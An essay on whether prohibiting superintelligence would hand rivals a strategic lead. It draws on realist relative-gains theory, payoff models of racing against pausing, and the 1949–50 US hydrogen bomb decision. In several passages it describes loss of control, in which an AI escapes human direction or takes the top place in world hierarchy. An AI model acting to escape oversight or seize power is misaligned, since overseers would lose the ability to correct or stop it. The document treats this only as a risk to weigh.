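# Does restraint on superintelligence hand the advantage to rivals? Relative gains, unilateral restraint and the risk of losing control

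## The argument that restraint hands the lead to a rival

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly outperforms humans on almost all cognitive tasks. Many leading AI companies aim to build one within the coming decade, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, wants governments to prohibit this. One of the main objections comes from realism, the school of international relations which holds that states must provide for their own security because no government stands above them. On this view, a ban gives an advantage to any country that ignores it, because it restrains only the countries that comply. If democracies stopped and China or another rival continued, the rival would have the world's most powerful technology and the democracies would have no way to counter it.

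Supporters of a ban worry most about loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer direct, correct or stop an advanced AI system. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, list this alongside two dangers familiar from older arms races, being overtaken by a rival and stumbling into war. A state with a decisive lead in superintelligence might replace the present anarchy among states with a hierarchy that it leads. But they point out that a system that escaped human control could take the top place instead.

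### A taboo on building

A taboo is a prohibition that people keep because breaking it seems unthinkable or shameful, not only because they fear the consequences. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald did the most to establish the term in security studies. *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) examines why no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation explains much but not all of that record. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam or in the Gulf War of 1991, although its opponents had none of their own. Tannenwald found evidence that American officials had come to regard the weapons as illegitimate as well as risky.

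The nuclear taboo covers only the use of nuclear weapons, so nuclear states that observe it have kept their arsenals and could retaliate in kind against a state that broke it. A taboo on developing superintelligence would also rule out possession, leaving a state that honoured it with nothing comparable in reserve. Violations would also be harder to detect. A nuclear explosion becomes public within hours, whereas AI, as Rendall and colleagues observe, is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and estimates of a system's capabilities are often wrong.

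No such taboo exists yet. The closest thing to a proposal for one is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the institute released on 22 October 2025. Its single operative sentence calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", not to be lifted before there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg Government reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) that the signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The institute's page now shows 71,390 signatures.

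A prohibition with written conditions for lifting it is weaker than a taboo in Tannenwald's sense, because people don't set conditions for allowing something they consider unthinkable. Such a prohibition could perhaps grow into a taboo. More important for the realist objection, the two conditions concern safety and consent, not what other states are doing. A government that adopted the text unilaterally would therefore be bound by it whatever its rivals did.

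The scope of the ban also depends on how superintelligence is defined. The institute defines it as systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026, sets a lower threshold. It would cover any system that matches or exceeds human capabilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. With a lower threshold, a ban restricts development sooner, and an abstaining country gives up more commercial and military value.

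### The premises

Set out in full, the realist argument has five steps.

1. No authority above states can enforce a norm against building superintelligence.
2. Superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.
3. Democracies would comply with the norm more fully than autocracies, because their press, courts and voters would hold them to it.
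4. A rival would therefore build superintelligence while the democracies abstained.
5. For the democracies, that outcome is worse than a race.

The conclusion is that democracies should not honour the taboo, however sincerely they share the fears behind it.

Few people dispute that arms control treaties lack an outside enforcer, which leaves their members to punish violators themselves. The argument depends far more on the claim about decisive advantage, because without it a rival's superintelligence would be like any other industrial lead, unwelcome but recoverable. The usual case for that claim starts from AI that can do AI research. Such systems would help to design better successors, which would do the research faster still, in a loop researchers call an intelligence explosion. Since software can be copied, the first country to build such systems might soon have a workforce of artificial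 researchers larger and more capable than any human one. Rendall and colleagues cite writers who think this could let a state take over the world, and analysts who fear it could let a state find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that nothing gets through. Either would strip the rival of its nuclear deterrent.

They also cite doubters, including the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could thwart such schemes and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others expect espionage to erase any lead quickly, or point out that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production. The evidence cannot settle this, because nobody has built a superintelligence. But a government might reasonably act on the possibility that the doubters are wrong, and that is enough to start a race.

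The claim about unequal compliance rests on a plausible mechanism. A democratic government that accepted a ban and then ran a secret programme would have to hide it from legislators, reporters and its own employees, any of whom could expose it. An autocracy has fewer such people to fear, and realists cite the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme as a precedent. But the mechanism only works once a democracy has accepted the taboo, and the United States has not. Polling by the Future of Life Institute found that 64% of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. President Trump nevertheless dismissed calls for guardrails in September 2026, implying that only China would gain from a slowdown, as The New Republic reported in *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails*.

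Even if all of this is right, a rival would build superintelligence only if it had the means and wanted to. An autocracy that feared losing control of the system might hold back out of self-interest, even without a press or courts to force it to.

The last step compares two bad outcomes, losing control of superintelligence and living under a rival's lead, and it is where realists and their critics disagree most. A realist can grant that superintelligence may escape control and still prefer to race. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued against the Sanders–Casar bill on these grounds in *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026). He wrote that an American ban would hand Beijing a strategic advantage "while doing nothing to eliminate the underlying risks". On this view,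 if someone is going to build the system anyway, it is better for a democracy to do it. Critics reply that racing can increase the danger, because two states in a close race have more reason to skimp on safety than a single builder with no close rival. Whether democracies are better off racing therefore depends on how much their participation raises the chance that everyone loses, and on how bad it would be to live under the rival's lead.

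### Vance's question and the American Enterprise Institute's answer

In a May 2025 interview for the *New York Times*, the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know. He asked whether China would carry on if America paused, and whether Americans would then find themselves enslaved to AI under Chinese control.

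This is the realist argument, put as a question. Vance did not claim to know what China would do, and a credible answer could in principle have changed his view. He has been less tentative about the value of the lead. In a radio interview with Glenn Beck, reported in Blaze Media's *'Full pedal to the metal'*, he said that the United States was ahead of China and that the race to keep its dominance would be critical. In December 2026 he told students in Alabama that superintelligence "will be just fine" so long as man stays in control of the machines, according to The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address*. Supporters of a ban doubt that anyone yet knows how to keep that control.

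The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, made the argument more firmly five days after the Statement appeared. James Pethokoukis wrote there on 27 October 2025 that a moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, quotes the line as a precise statement of the logic it disputes. As evidence of Chinese intentions, AEI cited a roadmap towards superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment, from Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026).

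A company's roadmap is weaker evidence than a state programme would be. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. But Chinese firms with that ambition and that much money might build it without Beijing deciding to race, unless the government stopped them.

### Absolute and relative gains

Pethokoukis combines two complaints that are easy to confuse. Delayed innovation reduces a state's absolute gains, which are what it gains in itself, while an advantage to China reduces America's relative gains, which are what it gains compared with its rival. Suppose an arrangement gives the United States 5 more units of some good and China 8 more. The United States gains 5 in absolute terms but loses 3 relative to China. A government that cared only about prosperity would accept the arrangement, while one that feared what China might do with the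 extra 3 might refuse.

Castro makes both complaints too. The medical breakthroughs and lower costs he expects from advanced AI would be worth having even if China did not exist. So would the benefits of open inquiry described in ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), which rests partly on the claim that nations restricting inquiry have fallen behind. Pethokoukis isolates the relative concern better with a thought experiment in *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington* (2026). He asks American readers to imagine a news alert in late 2022 that a Chinese company, perhaps Alibaba or DeepSeek, had unveiled a powerful AI. The technology and its uses are much the same as those of the AI that American firms did unveil, but a Chinese company owns it.

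The realist argument depends on concern about relative gains. A democracy that gave up some growth for safety would be making an ordinary trade-off, like those governments make when they license drugs or reactors. Restraint becomes a matter of national survival only if the rival can turn its larger gain into power over the democracy, and political scientists have long disagreed about how often rivals can do this.

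### Two games

Roussel and colleagues report that most critics of a moratorium object that it isn't feasible. These critics say that states might all prefer a mutual halt, yet each would still have reason to defect. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Other writers think the situation is closer to a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races.

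The two games differ in how a state ranks the four possible results.

| A state's ranking | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Best | It races, the rival pauses | Both pause |
| Second | Both pause | It races, the rival pauses |
| Third | Both race | Both race |
| Worst | It pauses, the rival races | It pauses, the rival races |

In both columns, a state's worst outcome is pausing while its rival races, which game theorists call the sucker's payoff. The columns differ in what the state prefers if its rival pauses. In the prisoner's dilemma it still prefers to race, so a rival's promise of restraint only makes racing more attractive. In the trust dilemma it prefers to pause as well.

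Suppose the four results are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 from best to worst, and let *p* be the probability that the rival pauses. In the prisoner's dilemma, pausing is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, and racing is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*. Racing is better by one point at every value of *p*, so better intelligence about the rival would not change the choice. In the trust dilemma, pausing is worth 1 + 3*p* and racing is worth 2 + *p*, so pausing is better once *p* exceeds one half. If the sucker's payoff, for pausing while the rival races, is −5 instead of 1, then pausing is worth 9*p* − 5 and is better only when *p* exceeds seven eighths. These numbers are arbitrary, but in general, the more a state fears pausing alone, the more certain it must be that its rival will pause too, even when both would prefer a mutual pause.

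Vance's question about what China will do matters in a trust dilemma, where the best choice depends on the rival's, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is best either way. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* gives one reason to think the trust dilemma is the right model. If superintelligence did confer a decisive military advantage, China would rationally see an American project as a threat to its existence, and the race could lead to a great-power conflict or a loss of control. Racing while China pauses would then be less attractive. But if China is certain to race, as Castro flatly predicts, racing is the better choice in both games, provided that pausing alone really is the worst result.

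Both games assume that pausing while a rival races is worse than a mutual race. Someone who thinks a mutual race is very likely to end in catastrophe, and less likely to if one side drops out, could prefer to pause even alone. The Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven finds a hidden assumption in the case for racing, that the harm from losing control of superintelligence would be smaller than the benefit of technological supremacy.

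### Unilateral and conditional restraint

The Statement does not mention rivals, so it leaves open how a government would carry it out. Unilateral restraint means holding back whatever rivals do. Conditional restraint means holding back only while rivals do the same, or for a set time to see whether they will.

Some of the firmest supporters of a ban on superintelligence oppose a unilateral one. ControlAI, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, calls a ban on new American data centres "unilateral disarmament" in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*. It argues, much as a realist would, that stopping American companies is not enough because others could still build superintelligence abroad. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers draft text for the conditional alternative, an agreement with verification, led by the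 United States and China, that would postpone superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist, potentially for decades.

The Sanders–Casar bill falls between the two. It would ban superintelligence at home, with up to 20 years in prison for offenders, and according to the sponsors' summary, none of the domestic prohibitions depends on what China does. It would also commit the United States to seek international agreements and to use export controls to prevent development elsewhere. Sanders had already urged Trump and Xi Jinping to make progress towards a treaty in May 2026, in the *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*. Castro's objection applies directly to the domestic ban but hardly at all to the treaty.

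The five premises are not enough to make the case against conditional restraint. A state that resumes work when its rival does is exposed only between the rival's breach and its own recovery. Arms controllers use "breakout" to mean leaving an agreement and resuming the forbidden activity, and "breakout time" to mean how long the violator needs to gain an advantage by doing so. The realist therefore has to add that the breach would go undetected, or that breakout time would be too short for the other side to catch up. An intelligence explosion would make the second claim much easier to believe, since a head start of a few months might then be decisive.

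## When states refuse cooperation because a rival gains more

Kenneth Waltz, the founder of structural realism, argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that when a bargain would benefit both sides, insecure states ask "Who will gain more?" If two states split their gains two to one, the state with the larger share could later use the difference to damage or destroy the other. Even if neither is hostile when they sign, each is unsure what the other will want in ten years. With no government above them to appeal to, that uncertainty may be enough to make them reject the bargain.

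### Cheating and unequal gains

In the 1980s a rival school, the neoliberal institutionalists, accepted much of Waltz's picture but was more hopeful about cooperation. They saw cheating as the main obstacle and thought international institutions could help states overcome it. Joseph Grieco replied in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that they had misread realism. Anarchy means that no one enforces treaties, but Grieco argued that it also means no one protects a state if another decides to destroy it. A state therefore has reason to fear a partner that gains more from cooperation, even if that partner keeps every promise.

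Much of the argument over a ban on superintelligence is about cheating. Reliable inspection of data centres would ease the fear that China was building in secret, but it would not reassure an American official who thought a pause would give Chinese chipmakers time to catch up even if both sides kept to it. A Chinese official might worry instead that a pause would lock in an American lead.

Grieco expressed the idea as a formula for what an outcome is worth to a state:

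U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own payoff, W is its rival's, and k is the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. When k is zero, the state cares only about its absolute gains. The larger k is, the more a rival's advantage reduces the value of the state's own gain. In the earlier example, the United States gains 5 and China gains 8, so the arrangement is worth 5 − 3k to the United States. If refusing is worth nothing, it should accept as long as k is below 5/3. Grieco thought k was above zero even between allies.

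He also gave a stricter verbal version, in which a state will refuse or leave an arrangement if it believes its partners are gaining more, even when its own gains are large. In *Neo-institutional realism*, the Dutch political scientist Robert Lieshout (1992) showed that the two versions can give different results. Suppose a state expects 25 units from a bargain and its partner expects 60. Under the verbal rule, the state refuses. But if k is 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, and the state accepts because the result is above zero. Whether unequal gains block cooperation therefore depends on how large k is.

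Behaviour gives only mixed evidence about k for the United States and China. Washington restricts exports of advanced chips, as a government worried about the gap would. But it has repeatedly loosened the restrictions, for example by letting Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this loosening as a sign that the American government has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

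Lieshout also complained that Grieco ignored the starting point. A state should compare a bargain with what will happen if it refuses, which may be much worse than the present. If the alternative to an unequal pause on superintelligence is a dangerous race, a government could resent the pause and still be right to prefer it.

### The security dilemma

Relative gains cause more trouble because a state often can't protect itself without threatening others. The security dilemma, as Robert Jervis (1978) describes it in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, is that many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone but burglars. But before the First World War, the strong navy Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade. British leaders saw clearly that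 a superior German fleet would expose Britain to invasion, but they often overlooked the threat their own fleet posed to Germany.

Jervis argued that this dilemma can trap states even when they all prefer mutual restraint, a situation called a trust dilemma. Each has to be confident that the others understand the situation, can control themselves and will continue to prefer mutual restraint. Leaders cannot bind their successors, so a partner that is sincere today may not be later. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might one day help states make binding commitments, though that would do little to help governments deciding whether to build it.

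A government may also fail to consider mutual restraint. Jervis found an example in a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared three cases: Britain builds a railway and Russia doesn't, Russia builds and Britain doesn't, and both build. It concluded that Britain should build. Jervis remarks that leaving out the case in which neither built strongly biased the analysis. Anyone who compares only an American lead in superintelligence with a Chinese one also leaves out the case in which neither country builds it.

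According to Jervis, cooperation becomes more likely when states gain more from mutual restraint, lose more from a mutual race, gain less from exploiting the other side, and expect the other side to cooperate. But he thought the fear of being exploited drove the security dilemma most strongly, which makes the sucker's payoff, the outcome for a state that cooperates while its rival cheats, especially important. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does before responding. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of minor upheavals on the Continent because the sea protected it, while Austria had strong neighbours on every side and could not wait for an aggressor to reveal its intentions.

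For Jervis, the best situation is one in which a state loses little if its partner cheats but loses a lot if cooperation collapses altogether. Superintelligence might meet only the second condition. If a race could end in loss of control, both sides would lose a lot from a collapse. But if the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, a state whose partner cheats may have no time to respond.

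Jervis also thought the dilemma eased when defence had the advantage over attack, and when states could tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. General-purpose AI makes that distinction difficult, because a system that can find flaws in software can help to repair them or exploit them. It is less clear whether AI will favour attack or defence. Some analysts fear that it will favour attackers, for instance by helping them to invent new biological weapons. Others want to develop AI that favours defenders, and Rendall and colleagues say more research is needed on whether this can be done.

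### When the gap matters less

Two papers published in 1991 set limits on the realist argument. Duncan Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* found that concern for relative gains does hinder cooperation between two states, but that the effect weakens as more states compete. Suppose ten evenly matched states share a region, and two of them make a deal that gives one a gain of 5 and the other a gain of 8. The first state falls 3 behind its partner but pulls 5 ahead of each of the other eight. Its nine rivals gain an average of less than 1, so the deal improves its position if it measures itself against that average. If there were only two states, the same deal would leave it behind.

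Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less when the underlying game is not a prisoner's dilemma. Grieco objected to some of Snidal's assumptions in a 1993 exchange, and Snidal answered with a further proof that his main result, about the number of states, did not depend on them.

The second limit concerns what a rival can do with its gains. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced the problem to the constraints that states face, while others had traced it to states' preferences. The states in his model want only to do well for themselves. When the expected losses from fighting are small enough to make war a real option, a state that has gained more can use its advantage to attack, so its partner refuses to cooperate. When the expected losses are too large, states with the same preferences can cooperate, because neither can do much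 with a relative gain.

If Powell is right, k depends on whether a government thinks its rival can turn gains into military force it could use without unacceptable losses, so k is not a fixed trait of the government. The United States might then worry little about Chinese gains from medical AI but a lot about Chinese gains from AI that could track submarines. Superintelligence is a hard case because a single system might be able to do both medical research and submarine tracking.

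### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. The United States and China each decide whether to pause or race. If both pause, each gets 4. If one races alone, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Grieco's formula gives the value of each outcome to a state with sensitivity k. The last column also subtracts each side's expected loss from a shared danger. That loss is x when one side races and y when both do.

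| Outcome | Own payoff | Rival's payoff | Value with k | Value with k and shared danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 3 | 0 | 3 + 3k | 3 + 3k − x |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 − y |
| It pauses, the rival races | 0 | 3 | −3k | −3k − x |

If we set aside the shared danger for now, the game at k = 0 is a trust dilemma, since each side does best by pausing if the other pauses (4 against 3). As k rises, the state puts more value on the gap it would open by racing alone. Once k exceeds 1/3, racing alone is worth more than 4 and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, even though the absolute payoffs haven't changed. Both governments would then race, even if they knew that a mutual pause would leave them better off in absolute terms.

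Trust becomes harder to sustain well before that point. If *p* is the probability that the rival pauses, then pausing is worth 4*p* − 3k(1 − *p*) and racing is worth (3 + 3k)*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Pausing is better when *p* exceeds 2/3 + k. A state with k = 0 needs to be about 67% confident that its rival will pause, and a state with k = 0.2 about 87%. At k = 1/3, even a state that is certain its rival will pause is indifferent between pausing and racing.

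An unequal pause is harder to sustain, as Grieco would expect. Suppose a mutual pause still gave the United States 4 but gave China 5. The pause would now be worth 4 − k to the United States, and racing while China paused would still be worth 3 + 3k. The United States would prefer to race once k passed 1/4 instead of 1/3, even though China had not cheated and the United States had lost nothing in absolute terms.

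### Adding a danger that both sides share

Now suppose that racing by either country could lead to a disaster for both, such as loss of control. This risk lowers the value of racing alone by x, to 3 + 3k − x. If the rival pauses, pausing too is then best as long as k is at most (1 + x)/3. If x is 3, the limit on k rises from 1/3 to 4/3.

A shared danger can turn a prisoner's dilemma back into a trust dilemma. Without one, a state with k = 1/2 would race whatever its rival did. With x = 3 and y = 4, it values a mutual pause at 4, racing alone at 1.5, a mutual race at −2 and pausing alone at −4.5. It now prefers to pause if its rival does, and it will pause if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Persuading both governments that the danger is real could therefore help a treaty as much as persuading them to trust each other.

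It would do much less for unilateral restraint. Against a rival that races anyway, pausing is worth −3k − x and racing is worth 2 − y. Pausing is at least as good only if

y − x ≥ 2 + 3k

Pausing alone makes sense for a state only if it lowers the danger by enough to make up for the ground lost to its rival. At k = 1/2, the danger from two racers would have to exceed the danger from one by at least 3.5. Only this difference matters, so if one racer is as dangerous as two, x and y are equal and a state never benefits from pausing alone, even if both are 1,000.

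There are good reasons to think that one state dropping out of the race might lower the danger. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would leave less time to make AI safe, divert money and researchers from that work, encourage secrecy and make joint safety research harder. With one side out, the other could slow down without fear of losing, but it might not choose to. Rendall and colleagues also describe what they call the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone. If the remaining racer is that actor, a careful state that drops out removes little of the danger.

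Some supporters of racing go further and claim that a careful state reduces the danger by staying in the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would let the United States give up part of it to work on safety at the critical moment. In terms of the example, y might then be smaller than x. Rendall and colleagues doubt this, because the plan requires China not to attack while it still can and an American government that would actually give up some of its lead for safety, a subject in which they find the Trump administration has shown little interest. Researchers have used formal models of a Chinese–American race to try to work out how the danger depends on the number of racers and the distance between them.

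### Survival and the gap

The shared danger reveals a problem with the realist case. An equal loss to both sides lowers V and W by the same amount, leaving the gap, W − V, unchanged. A state that cared only about this gap would value a mutual pause at 0, racing alone at 3, a mutual race at 0 and pausing alone at −3. Racing would be its best choice whatever the rival did and however large x and y were, even if racing destroyed both states.

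The result also holds if the danger is a chance of catastrophe rather than a fixed loss. Suppose a state that races alone has a probability *c* of causing a catastrophe that leaves both states with nothing. The expected gap in its favour shrinks to 3(1 − *c*), which is above zero unless catastrophe is certain. A state that cared only about the gap would therefore race even if *c* were 99%.

Few realists would defend such a policy. Waltz held that a state must secure its survival before it can pursue any other goal. Grieco held that states watch their relative position closely because they are "driven by an interest in survival" (quoted by the Open University). Concern for relative position is a means of survival, so it can't justify a policy that is more likely to destroy the state than save it.

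Lieshout made a similar point in 1992, though not about AI. A state will join an alliance against a common enemy that would otherwise destroy it, even if it hates that an ally will gain far more. In the game of chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other, a driver will swerve and let the other win if the alternative is a fatal crash. An AI system outside human control could be such a common enemy for the United States and China, since both would lose to it.

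Realists reply that conquest can destroy a state as surely as catastrophe can. Jervis himself described loss of sovereignty as the worst that can happen to a state that cooperates with a partner that defects. Someone who expects a rival's superintelligence to end their country's independence is weighing one threat to survival against another. During the Cold War, some people said "better dead than Red". Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

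This answer keeps the realist's position from being absurd, but it also makes the argument depend on probabilities. In an invented example, a democracy that pauses alone faces a 20% chance of human extinction and a 40% chance of subjugation by its rival. If it races, the chances are 35% and 15%. A government that thinks the two outcomes are equally bad should race, because racing lowers the combined risk from 60% to 50%. If it thinks extinction is twice as bad as subjugation, it should pause, because counting extinction double gives pausing a score of 80 and racing a worse score of 85. Realists and their critics could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about what to do, because they weigh the outcomes differently.

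Rivals that want to survive also have a reason to cooperate on safety while competing on everything else, because no state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues compare this with the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing methods for controlling AI could lower x and y without requiring either side to stop. The comparison is imperfect because a better method of making AI do what its owners want could also make it more useful to their armed forces, whereas a lock on a warhead doesn't make the warhead more powerful.

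### How well superintelligence fits the theory

The United States and China lead AI development, so Snidal's point about numbers is little reassurance. Lieshout argued that unequal power makes states less sensitive to gaps, but that is unlikely to help much between two superpowers. A larger field may not make a pause easier either, because any outsider that carries on gains ground on everyone who pauses, whereas a trade deal lifts its members above outsiders. A 2020 survey counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. Most may never come near the frontier, but the two leaders would have to worry about any that could.

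Powell's condition is much more uncertain, given the dispute over whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. If nuclear deterrence survived, an attack would still be disastrous for the attacker, and a rival's lead would matter more for prosperity and influence than for survival. If deterrence failed, the lead would threaten a state's survival. Fear of such a lead could itself cause a war, because states have sometimes fought to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage they expected. Rendall and colleagues think that governments would hesitate to attack a nuclear power over research that looked harmless, but might take the risk if they could see an intelligence explosion under way.

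The size of the shared danger is also in dispute. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review in which Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. They also cite a survey from the same year in which 40% of AI researchers gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Neither source gives a value for x or y, let alone the difference between them.

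Governments will act on the danger they perceive. Jervis distinguished a state's actual vulnerability from the vulnerability its leaders feel, and noted that leaders who agree about the facts can still differ over how much they will sacrifice for extra security. His example was the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while its advocates expected catastrophe. Policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction may feel little need to attack a rival that is building it, but they may also see little reason to stop building it themselves.

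## The American decision to build the hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950

The hydrogen bomb dispute that Jervis mentioned is the closest precedent for a debate about forgoing superintelligence. The United States was ahead in nuclear weapons, and its leaders had to decide whether to forgo a far more destructive bomb that the Soviet Union might build anyway.

On 23 September 1949 President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. The test ended an American monopoly that many people thought made up for the communist states' larger armies. It surprised most officials, but according to *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975), most American atomic scientists had expected in 1945 that the Soviets would need four or five years, and they took four years and six weeks. Herbert York, a physicist, had worked on the hydrogen bomb and became the first director of the Livermore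 weapons laboratory.

Most of the proposed responses would have expanded existing programmes, but the "Super", or hydrogen bomb, would be a new kind of weapon. Atomic bombs release energy by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. The Super would use a fission bomb to ignite deuterium, a form of hydrogen whose nuclei release energy when they fuse. Deuterium was cheap, and adding more of it would make a bigger explosion, so only the difficulty of delivering the bomb limited its power. Officials expected it to be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. In October Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, urged his colleagues to pursue the Super with an effort on the scale of the wartime atomic project.

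### Unqualified and conditional renunciation

The commission consulted its scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory. Eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October. They opposed developing the Super, although the report of the General Advisory Committee (1949) gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of producing it within five years. They still recommended work towards producing more fission bombs, developing tactical ones, and testing "boosting", which uses a little fusion fuel to make a fission bomb more efficient.

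All eight hoped that the Super could be avoided and thought it would be wrong to commit to an all-out effort at that moment. They disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unqualified commitment not to build it. In their annex, they warned that the Super might become "a weapon of genocide". They doubted that an American programme would deter a Soviet one. They argued that if the Soviets ever used a Super, America's large stock of atomic bombs could inflict comparable damage in reply. They also hoped that American restraint would set an example that put some limit on the totality of war.

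The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They suggested that Truman condemn it and invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. The pledge would not need inspectors, because no country could be confident that its Super worked without testing it, and other countries would probably detect the test. They added that the atomic stockpile gave the United States adequate means of retaliating if another country produced or used a Super.

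The committee's main report says that some members wanted America's commitment not to build the bomb to depend on the Soviet response. Fermi and Rabi's annex does not say so outright, and York describes the link as loose, but *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) concludes that Fermi reluctantly thought America would have to build the bomb if the Soviets did. The majority therefore proposed unilateral restraint, while Fermi and Rabi wanted something close to conditional restraint.

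The commissioners were divided as well. In *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), a memorandum that their chairman, David Lilienthal, sent to Truman, three of them advised against building the Super at that time. One of them, Henry Smyth, wanted Truman to offer new talks on international control and to review the decision early if they failed. He pointed out that a decision not to build would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. The other two commissioners, Gordon Dean and Strauss, also wanted to negotiate, through a secret approach to Moscow about controls, but they had already concluded that the United States should build the bomb if that approach failed or could not be made soon.

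### The case for building

By 25 November Strauss no longer mentioned an approach to Moscow. Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, argued that it was unwise to renounce unilaterally any weapon that an enemy could reasonably be expected to possess. He did not think moral arguments would sway a "government of atheists". He thought the bomb might take only about two years to develop, so he feared that a Soviet programme begun some years earlier could be nearly finished. He also wrote that the Kremlin would not believe an American renunciation, and that reversing it during a crisis might look like a statement of hostile intent.

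The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) put the objection in terms close to the sucker's payoff. They wrote that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon and the United States not to, and that American restraint would not stop others from developing it. They expected the bomb to add flexibility to war plans and perhaps to deter war, and they thought these considerations decisively outweighed the moral objections. They did not explain in their memorandum why a Soviet monopoly on the Super would be intolerable while the United States still had a large atomic arsenal, a point the advisory committee had raised.

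Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, had campaigned for the hydrogen bomb longer than anyone. He had told Fermi in October 1945 that if the bomb was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it", and that the most anyone could do was delay it by some years. He also thought international control would have a firmer basis if people knew the full extent of the problem. Other supporters were reluctant. The chemist Harold Urey said he was very unhappy to conclude that the bomb should be built, but he did not think "we should intentionally lose the armaments race" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2011). He thought losing it would mean losing American liberties.

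### Truman's decision

Very few people took part in the debate, because the government kept it secret. Truman asked Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, Lilienthal and the secretary of defence to advise him together. Acheson talked to Oppenheimer and Conant but could not understand why they thought the Soviets might follow an American example of restraint. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave solid reasons for this hope.

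On 31 January 1950 the three advisers met Truman for seven minutes and recommended going ahead. According to Acheson's assistant, who probably heard the story from Acheson, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" When everyone nodded, he said that in that case there was no choice. He announced the same day that work would continue on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

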